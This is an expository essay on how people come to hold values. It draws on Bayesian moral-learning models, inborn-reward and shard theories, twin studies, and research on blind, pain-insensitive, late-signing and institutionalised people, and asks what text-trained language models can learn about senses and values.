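A child may see her mother lend money to a cousin and ignore a stranger, but she rarely hears general principles about whose interests count for how much. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how she could infer principles from such scenes that also cover people she has never met.

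The model uses Bayesian inference. A learner starts by giving each possible explanation a probability, called a prior, and raises it if the explanation predicts what she then sees. In a *hierarchical* model, the learner also learns the priors from experience. A new pupil whose first three teachers all punish late homework will expect the same from the fourth, because she has been learning about the school while learning about the teachers. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), this "blessing of abstraction" helps explain how people learn so much from so little data.

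In the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a person's utility adds up her own welfare and other people's:

U = (1 − g) × own welfare + g × Σ (a × the other person's welfare)

The number *g* is how much she cares about others overall, and *a* is the weight she gives to a particular person. She calculates *a* by adding up weights for the relationships that apply: kin, members of her own group, people who return her favours, members of a wider cooperative community, and everyone. A further term, *φ*, covers personal feelings, such as love, that don't follow from any principle.

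Suppose the mother's weights are 0.4 for herself, 0.3 for kin, and 0.1 each for her group, for everyone and for people who return favours, so g is 0.6. A cousin in her group gets a weight of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, and a stranger from outside it gets 0.1. If she can give up 10 units of welfare to give someone else 40, helping the cousin is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 = 8 to her, and helping the stranger is worth −1.6. A child who has estimated these weights can predict how her mother would treat a cousin who arrives from abroad.

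A learner also has less to learn if it learns principles. Among 20 people there are 380 separate facts about how much one person values another, but only 120 weights, because each person has one weight for each of six principles (the sixth is the weight on oneself). If members of a group have similar weights, a dozen group averages give the learner a good start.

The researchers tested this on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. Each learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 different choices, made mostly by relatives and members of the learner's own group. The learners quickly worked out the values of those people. But even after seeing many different situations, they stayed very unsure about the values of the other group, whose choices they seldom saw.

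### From knowing other people's values to adopting them

A learner who can infer other people's weights still has to settle on her own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways to do this. In *external alignment*, she moves her weights towards those of the people she values, starting with whoever looks after her. In *internal alignment*, she changes her principles to fit her feelings about particular people. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and this fondness conflicts with the principles Huck grew up with. Huck can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to people outside his group.

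Another simulation followed such changes over generations. Everyone started out caring mostly about kin and their own group, and in each generation some people became attached to somebody besides their caregiver. When 25% formed such attachments at random, impartial principles outweighed the narrow ones after three generations. The same change took about ten generations when people became attached mainly to those they met often, who mostly belonged to their own group. When only 5% formed attachments, little changed in either case. With internal alignment switched off, almost nothing changed, whatever the percentage.

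These results depend on rules the researchers chose and on a simulated society with two equal groups. They show that the mechanism could widen people's concern, not that it has done so in history. The mechanism can also work in reverse, as when a simulated learner came to hate one person and narrowed her principles.

Experiments give some support to the idea that people infer preferences instead of copying acts. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024), participants learned from feedback how a "Teacher" wanted to respond to unequal outcomes, and took on some of the Teacher's dislike of inequality. The researchers fitted six models to the participants' choices, and a model in which participants inferred the Teacher's guilt and envy fitted better than three in which they learned the worth of each response by reinforcement. *Inferring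 Hidden Motives* (2025), which presents another Bayesian model of this kind, cautions that such a model specifies the problem an observer has to solve, and that the brain may solve it by other means.

The model also needs the learner to value someone to begin with, which inference cannot supply. In external alignment, she moves her weights towards another person's in proportion to how much she already values that person. If she values nobody, she can know everyone's principles without adopting any. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by giving each learner an attachment to a caregiver from the start. They also regard the inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare as part of a universal human core that nobody has to infer.

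### Inborn rewards

In *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, explains where such starting points come from by dividing the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, and initially produces useless output. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions fixed by evolution. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a similar description, in which the cortex starts out a bit like an untrained neural network.

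The Steering Subsystem can act by itself. Mice, for example, seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and makes them run. But it matters for values mainly because it sends reward signals to the rest of the brain. Byrnes suggests that a squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in much the same way, but that the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while the person's rewards things like social status. He holds that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from these inborn rewards.

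The genome can give people a desire to get out of debt only indirectly. Each cortex learns the concept of debt for itself and stores it in its own way, so no inborn circuit could be wired to it in advance. The desire develops through a long interaction between inborn drives and learned concepts. How that interaction produces kindness is still unknown, and Byrnes's account is more a research programme than a finished theory.

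On his view, a proposal to bring up an AI like a child must include something that turns situations into rewards or errors, because an upbringing is not training data without it. A rock would learn nothing from a loving family, and a chess program in the same home, rewarded only for winning, would learn chess. Children mostly play with each other out of a desire that comes from them rather than from their upbringing.

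Training a machine to predict what happens in the house would not supply it either. The machine would learn when other people say they are hungry. If engineers gave it a hunger signal of its own, it would learn to ignore the signal, because the signal wouldn't help it predict what the family does next. Defenders of training by prediction reply that machines could learn from one another in conversation, where honest partners would get more useful information. But the machines in that proposal have already been trained on text from the internet, so they start with a great deal of knowledge that no child has.

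### Would a few inborn channels make values easier to infer?

If inborn rewards pass through a small number of channels, human values might be easier to learn than they look. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an essay of 2026, makes this argument with a formula by Abbeel and Ng for how many demonstrations of behaviour a learner needs:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations and k is the number of features of the world that the reward depends on. As before, γ is the weight on the next step compared with this one. The essay sets ε, the tolerated loss, at 0.1 and δ, the chance of failure, at 0.05. The formula then gives these approximate numbers:

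| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon, γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| Long horizon, γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

Reducing a thousand features to ten cuts the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of nearly 200. The essay suggests testing whether about ten features are enough by checking whether predictions of someone's choices improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that.

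The direction of the argument is sound, but we can infer little about people from its numbers. Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and fewer may be enough. Eighty years contain only about 42 million minutes, so people evidently learn from fewer demonstrations than the formula gives for long horizons. The formula also assumes that the learner already knows which features matter, and nobody has a list of the ten features.

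Commenters on the essay object that human values may be complicated even if a language model represents how good something is along a single direction in its internal numbers. The model may have a direction for elephants too, but one number would not explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them. Simple rewards can still produce complicated values, because a person's values also depend on a complicated life. The inborn rewards may not be simple either. Byrnes expects that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, and the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a far greater variety of cell types than the cortex, as one would expect if they held many separate drives.

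### Values learned within a lifetime

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, also assumes a mostly unformed cortex and a few crude inborn rewards, but attributes more of people's values to later experience. It describes values as patterns of thought and behaviour ("shards") that past rewards have strengthened and particular situations trigger. A toddler who gets biscuits at her grandmother's house acquires a habit of heading for the tin. Later she may want to visit for her grandmother's sake, even when there are no biscuits.

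On the podcast AXRP, Pope says that people's values partly show in which plans they think of. In Yudkowsky's example of rescuing one's mother from a burning building, people think of firefighters, so they need no rule against explosions. People also compare the plans they think of and pick the ones they prefer. The host, Daniel Filan, objects that plans may come to mind just because they are easy or familiar. Pope answers that social feedback and our own reflection help to separate values from other habits. Most people want to remain good, while a programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript has no similar wish to stay better at Python.

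A related account gives the largest role to language and culture. The brain forms concepts such as fairness and duty by learning to predict what a person sees and hears, including what other people say. When someone is fed and safe, inborn rewards offer little guidance, and she falls back on what people like her are supposed to do. Her brain can then attach reward to the concepts themselves, so that she feels bad about cheating even when nobody will find out. Approval also spreads between concepts that she often encounters together, which would explain why opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to cluster. The account is speculative as neuroscience, but it fits the speed at which values can change. American opinion on same-sex marriage reversed within a generation, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

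### The evidence on heritability

Studies of twins seem to count against both accounts. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49%. Political values are about 40% heritable, and researchers have found some heritability for moral and religious values too. Growing up in the same family usually explains little of how adults differ, whereas it should explain a lot if parents instilled their values in their children.

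In *Rethinking heritability*, Gamma and Liebrenz distinguish the technical measure of heritability from the more common biological idea. Genes build human legs, but most differences in how many legs people have come from accidents and disease, so the heritability of that number is low. Similarly, a heritability of 40% for political values means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in those values among the people studied, not that genes supply 40% of any one person's values.

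In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that we should expect personality to be heritable if people learn their values from inborn rewards, because people inherit different reward functions and so form different habits, even in similar surroundings. Parents have less influence than they might expect because they can praise a child only a few times a day and cannot see what she is thinking. If she enjoys defiant thoughts, each one rewards her, perhaps thousands of times a day. She also keeps learning after she leaves home. A commenter adds that genes can act through the body, since someone who is small and weak has more reason to learn to fear aggressive people.

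Heritability therefore rules out the idea that parents can give a child any values they like, but it is compatible with learning. It also doesn't measure the influence of a whole culture, because most twins in such a study share a country and a language, and what everybody shares cannot explain how they differ. The evidence does make it harder to treat the inborn part of values as a few crude rewards that are the same for everyone.

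### The same record without the inborn part

Suppose that engineers recorded everything a child saw, heard and touched in her first ten years, and trained a machine only to predict the recording. The explanations lead to different expectations about the result:

| Explanation | What the machine would probably learn | What it would still lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values follow from other values | What people want for the sake of something else | Anything it values for itself |
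| Inference of principles | How the family weighs people's interests, with poor estimates for outsiders | An attachment that would lead it to adopt those weights |
| Inborn rewards | A detailed model of the household | Social drives, and so any concern for the household |
| Shard theory | Concepts and predictions much like the child's | Rewards to build habits of its own |
| Language and culture | The family's ideas of right and wrong | A link between those ideas and its own actions |

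On all five accounts, the machine could represent many of the family's values without holding them. The accounts differ on how much the engineers would have to add. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues would build in some abstract principles and a tendency to adopt the values of the people the machine deals with. Too little built-in structure would make the machine learn slowly and generalise badly, while too much would prevent it from capturing the variety in people's moral views.

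Pope thinks that most human thinking comes from learning to predict, with a relatively small amount of learning from reward added, and that language models already learn similarly. He would copy the process that forms human values as closely as possible, because doing so might reproduce parts of those values that nobody has thought to specify. He compares this to having a painter copy a painting. A photograph would match the colours better, but the painter's copy would also have brushstrokes and the smell of paint.

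Byrnes expects social instincts to be much harder to supply than drives such as curiosity. Developers will include drives like curiosity because a machine needs them to become intelligent, but they can leave out the social instincts and still get a capable system. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of those instincts and yet understand the world and other people well. To put the instincts in, somebody would first have to find out exactly how they work and then persuade developers to use them.

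## What happens to values when a sense, language or company is missing?

A machine trained only to predict a child's experiences would have her whole record but none of her inborn drives. Some people have those drives but lacked a sense, a language or a steady caregiver when they were young. Their lives are natural experiments on deprivations that no researcher could ethically impose. If people who lack one kind of experience still understand and care about others in the usual way, human beings don't need that experience to do so.

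### What blind people know about seeing

Researchers have studied blindness from birth more than most of these losses. Locke, Hume and other philosophers concluded from thought experiments that blind and sighted people must have very different concepts. Some early educational psychologists thought that words such as "blue" meant nothing when a blind person used them.

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, tested this with 25 adults who were blind from birth and 22 sighted adults. Participants rated how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, from 1 to 7. The verbs described seeing, such as *peek* and *stare*, or giving off light, such as *glow* and *sparkle*. Each person rated about 2,000 pairs over six to eight hours. The researchers compared each group's average ratings with those of another sighted group, recruited online. For verbs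 of seeing, the correlation was 0.81 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted group. For verbs of light, it was 0.93 and 0.91. Both groups distinguished quick looks from long ones, bright lights from faint ones and steady lights from flickering ones.

Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that the blind participants only knew which words tend to occur together in conversation, partly because such ratings predict how people do on other tasks, such as sorting things into categories. Blind people also use these words sensibly. In an earlier study, a blind four-year-old called Kelly held out her hands when someone told her to look, but put an object in her pocket when asked to stop her mother from seeing it. She understood that looking meant touching for her and something else for her mother.

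Blind people's knowledge is less uniform on some other subjects. Some blind adults arrange colours in the same circle as sighted people do, while others give very different answers. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024), in *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, asked 21 blind and 22 sighted adults to rate the similarity of words in a brain scanner. For birds, blind participants' ratings had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of their own group, compared with 0.44 among sighted participants. For mammals, the figures were 0.38 and 0.62. Even so, animal words activated the same part of the brain in both groups. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* likewise found that blind and sighted people share much of their knowledge and differ most about animals. A likely reason is that people often mention peeking and staring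 but seldom describe how a crow differs from a seagull.

Two of the same researchers concluded in a 2012 review, *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, that sensory experience has only a modest effect on concepts. For values, this means a person can learn in considerable detail what an experience is like for others without having had it.

### What blind people understand about other minds

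To find out what others value, we need a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Sighted babies can learn this by watching where people look and how their faces change.

Blind adults seem able to reason about what other people believe and see without sight of their own. Pascual-Leone, Bedny and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, scanned 10 blind and 22 sighted adults as they listened to stories about people's beliefs, photographs or bodily sensations such as hunger. In both groups, the same brain regions responded more to the stories about beliefs, even when a character had formed the belief by seeing something. In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, 18 blind and 18 sighted people judged what an observer could tell about somebody by looking. Both groups thought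 that hair colour was easier to make out than eye colour and that longer, closer looks revealed more, although blind people's judgements about vision varied more.

Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo (2020), in *Social cognition in the blind brain*, combined 17 brain-imaging studies of 212 people blind from an early age and 267 sighted people. The tasks ranged from recognising voices to feeling casts of faces. They conclude that the "social brain" develops without sight, but their results support this less firmly than they state it. Their test for regions active in both groups found none, which they attribute to the small number of studies. A region on the right side of the brain did appear when they pooled all the participants, but one group could contribute more than the other to a pooled result. Most of the individual studies had reported some overlap. Whether blind people can understand others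 is a question about their behaviour, and brain scans are only indirect evidence of that.

Studies of blind children are less reassuring. Many use false-belief tasks, in which a child has to predict what someone will do or expect because of a mistaken belief. In one version, children hear a familiar song with an unexpected ending and have to say what ending an absent friend would expect. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with 45 blind and 37 sighted children, in which sighted children reliably passed such tests at 5.1 years and blind children at 6.7.

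Richardson and colleagues found a smaller difference in their own experiment. They read 20 stories to 12 blind and 21 sighted children aged 4 to 12, and asked questions about what the characters thought and wanted. The blind children answered 70% of the questions correctly and the sighted children 80%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included three sighted children from outside the age range. The blind children also did not do significantly worse on questions about what a character had seen, where we would expect blindness to matter most.

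Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, tested larger groups in China: 23 totally blind children, 33 with a little sight and 60 sighted children, all aged 7 to 10. The totally blind children scored lowest. Sighted children had full marks by age 8, and both visually impaired groups had them by 11. The groups also differed in vocabulary, which may explain some of the delay. Eight-year-olds with a little sight averaged 29 on a vocabulary test, while sighted eight-year-olds averaged 51. In a second study, Yang and colleagues asked 166 visually impaired people aged 7 to 19 to notice when a character had said something tactless by mistake. Older participants and those with better language did better, but their level of sight made no significant difference.

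Researchers disagree about how common the delay is. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found no delay on verbal tasks suited to blind children, but Yang and colleagues point out that 21 of its 24 children had some sight. According to *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, recent research suggests that only children whose blindness has a neurological cause are delayed. But Yang and colleagues excluded children with brain injuries or premature births and still found a delay, so neurological causes can't be the whole explanation. Most plausibly, sight makes it easier to start learning about other minds, and conversation allows most blind children to catch up.

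### What blind people feel and what they condemn

Blind people's emotions seem largely normal too. Valente, Theurel and Gentaz (2017), in *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions*, reviewed 21 studies and found that blind people spontaneously make the same faces as sighted people but have trouble producing an expression on request. In one early report, two children who were both deaf and blind showed the usual expressions of happiness, which they can't have copied from anyone's face. Company may still help to maintain these expressions. A study of 26 blind and 29 sighted children found that both groups made similar faces in the first year of life, but the blind children smiled and laughed less from the age of two or three.

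The causes of an emotion can differ between people more than the emotion itself. Valente and colleagues describe a study by Galati and Cattaneo, who asked 19 people blind from birth, 21 with impaired vision and 20 sighted people to recall four emotional episodes from daily life. The groups mostly reported the same emotions. Sighted people traced disgust mainly to things they had seen, while blind people traced it mostly to other people's bad behavior, such as ignoring their disability or refusing to help. Blind people also tended to be surprised by managing something they hadn't thought they could do, whereas sighted people mentioned unexpected visits or news.

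The larger share of wrongdoing among the disgusting experiences blind people recalled doesn't show that they have a stronger moral sense. They have fewer disgusting sights to recall, such as rotten meat, so wrongdoing would make up a larger share even if it disgusted them no more than it disgusts anyone else. They may also encounter more wrongdoing, since strangers don't refuse to help sighted people in the same way. In fear memories, sighted people recalled danger to others as often as danger to themselves, but blind people recalled only danger to themselves. Blind people may worry less about others, or they may recall less danger to others because people often notice it by sight. With about 20 people in each group, the study is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

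Few studies have directly examined moral judgement in blind people. *Moral and cognitive reasoning features in congenitally blind children* used the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory to compare blind children aged 6 to 12 with sighted children of the same age and social background. The blind children's moral reasoning developed more slowly overall, but their ideas about punishment and sharing seemed to develop in the same way as those of sighted children. Blind and sighted adults might also differ in their moral judgements. In experiments with sighted people, those who tend to think in pictures were more likely to disapprove of sacrificing one person to save several, apparently because they pictured the victim more than the people saved.

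### People who have never felt pain

Being born unable to feel pain is a more direct test for values than blindness, because so much of morality concerns hurting people. People with this rare condition can break a bone without noticing. We might expect them to know as little about pain as Locke thought blind people knew about colour.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, studied about a dozen people with congenital insensitivity to pain. The patients rated the pain of events described in words much as other people did, and they judged pain from facial expressions about as well. But when they watched video clips that showed an injury without any visible or audible reaction to it, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings than other people and found the clips less unpleasant to watch. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy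 rated the pain in the clips higher, while ordinary participants showed no such relationship.

In a second study, *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009), Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned a similarly small group of patients as they looked at images of other people's pain. The patients showed normal responses in two brain regions that usually respond both to one's own pain and to other people's.

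Someone with this condition would probably know that a scorpion sting hurt if the victim cried out, but might underestimate the pain if the victim kept quiet. Other people's reactions and descriptions seem to make up for most of what the patients lack. The patients have other unpleasant experiences, such as grief and fear, so the studies can't show how someone who had never suffered in any way would judge pain.

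### Deaf children without a language

Losing access to language affects theory of mind more than losing sight does. Many deaf children start learning a language late because they are born to hearing parents who don't know a sign language. Richardson and colleagues summarise several studies in which these children were slower to understand what others think, even on tests that needed no language. Deaf children who had signed from birth did not have this delay, so deafness itself can't be the cause.

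In some people the effect lasts into adulthood. Pyers and Senghas (2009) studied deaf people in Nicaragua, where a new sign language had emerged among pupils at schools for the deaf. The first pupils learned an early form of it with few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. As adults, they mostly failed a false-belief task that required little language, although they had spent many years among other people. When Pyers and Senghas tested the signers again about two years later, those whose language had developed had also improved on the task. The study included fewer than 20 signers, but the improvement over time suggests that language contributed to their understanding.

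Language matters here partly because beliefs are invisible. A child can see her aunt search the wrong drawer, but she will learn why much more easily if somebody says that the aunt *thinks* the keys are there. Language also lets people tell each other what they saw, felt and wanted, which is probably how blind people learn about seeing. The studies measure only whether people can represent beliefs. Someone who doesn't realise that her aunt is mistaken may still care a lot about her, although she will be less able to help.

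### Children without a steady caregiver

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project assigned children to different conditions at random, which the other studies could not do. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and their colleagues began with 136 children aged between about six months and two and a half years who lived in institutions in Romania's capital. Such institutions gave children food and shelter, but they had few staff for many children, and the staff changed with every shift. The researchers placed half of the children with foster families and left the other half in the usual care, though the authorities could later move those children to families, and many did leave the institutions.

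At three and a half, about 49% of the fostered children were securely attached to their caregiver, meaning roughly that they sought comfort from that person and were calmed by it. About 18% of the children who had stayed in the usual care were securely attached, as were 65% of local children who had always lived with their families. At about 12, boys from the foster group had fewer callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt, than boys who had stayed in the usual care. The researchers did not find this benefit for girls.

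Because the assignment was random, the fostered children's better outcomes can't be explained by families choosing healthier children. But the project doesn't show which part of family life made the difference, since a foster home also offers more conversation, play and variety. In the model by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a learner starts to adopt other people's values through her attachment to whoever looks after her. The Bucharest results fit this idea because they show that attachment depends on having someone to become attached to. They don't show whether the children then adopted anyone's values.

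### Comparing the losses

| What was missing | Understanding of other people | Feelings towards other people | Main weakness of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sight | Often late in children, typical in adults | Same emotions, partly different causes | Few direct studies of moral judgement |
| Pain | Normal from words and faces, too low from injuries alone | Weaker aversion to injuries without a visible reaction | About a dozen patients in each study |
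| Early language | Late, and in some adults still limited | Hardly tested by these studies | Less language also means less social contact |
| A steady caregiver | Not the focus of the results above | Fewer secure attachments, more callous traits in boys | Many things were missing at once |

A loss does the least damage when other people can make up for it by talking. A blind woman hears about sunsets from people who have seen them, and a man who feels no pain can learn from a friend's face that a burn hurts. Late language and a lack of care do more damage because they cut a child off from the people who would supply what is missing. This is evidence that, among the four kinds of breadth, variety in people can replace some variety in the senses. The Bucharest results contain no sign that working senses made up for missing company.

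Most of the table's results on blindness and late language concern representing other people's beliefs and feelings, rather than holding values. The evidence closest to holding values comes from the Bucharest project and from the patients' reactions to the video clips, and in both cases the loss had some effect.

### From people to machines

The studies show that testimony can give people detailed knowledge of an experience they never had, as when blind people learn the word *sparkle*. Much of what people write is testimony of this kind. This supports only part of the argument that a machine trained only on text could learn human values in the same way.

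However, each person in these studies lost one source of information and kept the others. Suppose a child can tell that her friend is upset from the friend's face, voice or words, and that each cue reveals this 80% of the time, independently of the others. With all three, she misses fewer than 1 in 100 cases. If she can't see faces, she misses 4 in 100, an increase that a small study would hardly detect. If she has only the words, she misses 20 in 100. So a small effect from losing one source doesn't mean that losing the rest would also have a small effect. The two deaf-blind children come closer to a test of this, but they still had touch, and the report was about their smiles.

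A blind person's other senses also help her interpret what she hears. Kelly could connect "look" with her mother because she already explored things with her hands. A model trained only on text has no such experience, so it would have to learn what "look" means entirely from the word's relations to other words. One of the replies to the objection about word patterns also doesn't apply to machines. Bedny and colleagues argue that blind people understand sentences about seeing partly because they use the same brain regions as sighted people to reason about them. A language model with a similar score would not have those brain regions. Researchers therefore need to test text-trained models directly to find out what they know about the senses.

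People may also be born with a capacity to understand others. Pascual-Leone and colleagues conclude that the brain's system for theory of mind depends on both innate factors and experience in an abstract form not tied to any one sense. MIT News, reporting on the same research, calls it an open question whether genes determine this organisation in advance or whether it depends on other experience, such as language. The prospects for a text-trained machine are better if language matters most. If genes matter most, blind adults reason normally because of something the machine lacks. Studies of blind people alone can't separate the effects of genes and language, because nearly all the participants had both.

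Human failures don't transfer directly to machines. The first Nicaraguan signers grew up with few signs for thinking and had trouble understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, but a language model is trained on more sentences about what people think than anyone could read in a lifetime. The Bucharest results also don't imply that an engineer's affection would make a machine kinder. Care affects children because they are born needing it, and there is no reason to assume that an ordinary language model has the same need.

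Among the people who feel no pain, those with more empathy tended to judge injuries to be worse. They had no pain of their own to draw on, so they may have made more effort to imagine the injuries. If so, caring about others improves a person's estimates of how much they suffer, and a machine without concern for others might misjudge the injuries that nobody has described to it. The evidence is a correlation among about a dozen people, and it could also be that a better grasp of pain makes people more concerned.

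## What can a machine learn about the world from one sense or from text alone?

A model trained only on text has to learn what words mean from other words. Philosophers have long disputed whether words learned this way can mean anything to the learner, and psychologists have recently begun to compare what models and people know about thousands of concepts.

### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, so she never learns what any of them refer to. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compares this learner to a computer that manipulates symbols by their shapes. The symbols mean something to the people who read them, and Harnad asks how they could mean something to the computer itself.

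*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposed solution. A learner's senses first produce *iconic* representations, analogue copies of what reaches the eye or ear, which the learner uses to tell things apart. The learner then reduces these to *categorical* representations, which keep only the features that identify a kind of thing, such as a horse. A name attached to such a category is a grounded symbol. With a basic stock of grounded symbols, the learner can get the rest of the language by combining them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

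So Harnad doesn't require a learner to sense everything it talks about, but a model trained on text alone lacks even the basic stock of words connected to the senses. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad's objection applied only to symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules for handling symbols. Language models instead represent words as long lists of numbers learned from data. When all the data are text, however, those numbers depend only on how words occur with other words, so the worry about the dictionary applies to them too.

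One reply is that other people have already done the sensing. When a man writes that he snatched his hand off the stove, his sentence carries information about heat and pain that he got from his own skin. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that models use "pre-grounded human content", but say that this circumvents the grounding problem without solving it. They compare how people and language models get from a question to a claim about the world. A person can read what others have written, and can also go and look. A language model has no equivalent of going to look, and the user has to interpret its output. Floridi and colleagues call an output sound if a well-informed person could have drawn all its claims from reliable human writing, and they call any other claim a hallucination. A sound output can still be false, because the human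 writing may be wrong.

For learning values, the accuracy of knowledge matters more than whether it is secondhand. Much of what anyone knows about other people's lives is secondhand. But a learner whose only source is text picks up the errors in that text. Well into the twentieth century, many doctors believed that newborn babies felt little or no pain. A model trained only on those doctors' writing would have learned the same belief, and could not have heard a baby cry as evidence against it.

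### Does thinking require senses?

Some critics hold that a system without senses can't think. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) states their argument as two premises, that language models lack sensory capacities and that genuine thought requires them. Chalmers disputes the second premise. One could also dispute the first, because text is a kind of input and many models also process images and sound.

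Chalmers does so with the idea of a *pure thinker*, a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything or form a mental image. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something similar, a man created in mid-air who can't see anything and whose limbs don't touch each other. He thought the man would still be sure that he existed. Avicenna's man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers also considers an AI system that has no senses but judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers takes the fact that we can conceive of such a system as a reason to believe that it is possible, unless something defeats the inference.

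Most of the possible defeaters he examines have a weak version and a strong one. Sensory experience is probably part of the concept *red* but probably not of the concept *two*. Some thoughts likewise depend on the thinker's body, surroundings or tools. A pure thinker would be ruled out only if *all* thoughts depended on such things, and there is much less evidence for that. Scientists might also discover that human thinking has a hidden essence that involves the senses. The AI system would then be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking", but he thinks schminking would be in many ways as good as thinking.

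Philosophers disagree about whether we can infer what is possible from what we can conceive. If we can, Chalmers has removed one argument against thinking machines. He doesn't claim to show that language models think, and he accepts that a being without senses could have only certain kinds of thought. Values seem to involve some thoughts that such a being could have and some that it couldn't. Dividing a sum of money fairly is close to arithmetic, whereas knowing how bad a burn feels is closer to knowing what red looks like. We can't work out from a general argument how much a text-trained model knows about each kind, so researchers have to check many concepts.

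### How models and people rate words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on 4,442 English words. They took the human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people had rated words on features such as how good or bad the thing is, how exciting, how large and how easy to picture. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The sixth sense was interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's body, such as hunger. A participant might have to say how much she experienced a flower by smelling it, and how much by moving her torso. (For the Glasgow features, the researchers used a larger set of 5,553 words.)

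The researchers tested four models from 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. The models got nearly the same instructions as the people. When asked how much they experienced something, the models answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience it. The study therefore measures how well models represent people's experience.

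Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as closely as another person would. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Non-sensory features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini, text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
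| PaLM, text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In a second comparison, the researchers looked at several features together. Pasta and roses both have a noticeable smell, but pasta is more like noodles because it also looks and tastes like them. The researchers calculated how far apart words were on all the features in a group, and checked whether the distances were similar for models and people. The OpenAI models matched people only slightly less well on the senses than on the non-sensory features, but much less well on movement. Google's models matched people much less well on both.

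Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results on movement. People may seldom describe how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More detailed descriptions could solve the first problem but not the second.

### What the models know about emotion

Three of the Glasgow features concern emotion, and values depend on these more than on the rest. GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad things are correlated at 0.93 with the average human ratings. The correlation was 0.90 for GPT-3.5, which was trained without images, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.78 for PaLM. Ratings of how exciting or calming things are matched people's less closely, with correlations of about 0.65 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about equally well at rating how much a word makes people feel in control.

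The researchers repeated some of these tests with other collections of human ratings. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini still scored between 0.83 and 0.88 on good and bad, but PaLM fell to 0.44. The OpenAI models fell to about 0.45 on excitement, and Gemini fell to 0.15. The good results for text-trained models are therefore most reliable when the ratings measure whether people find something good or bad.

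On that question, all four models agreed with individual people better than the people agreed with one another. A model can do this by learning only the opinion people share. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared opinion with her own quirks, and that two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.49. The shared opinion alone would then have a correlation of 0.7 with each person's ratings, so a model that had learned only that would predict other people's ratings better than any individual would. To predict what the woman at sea wants, it would also need information about her quirks.

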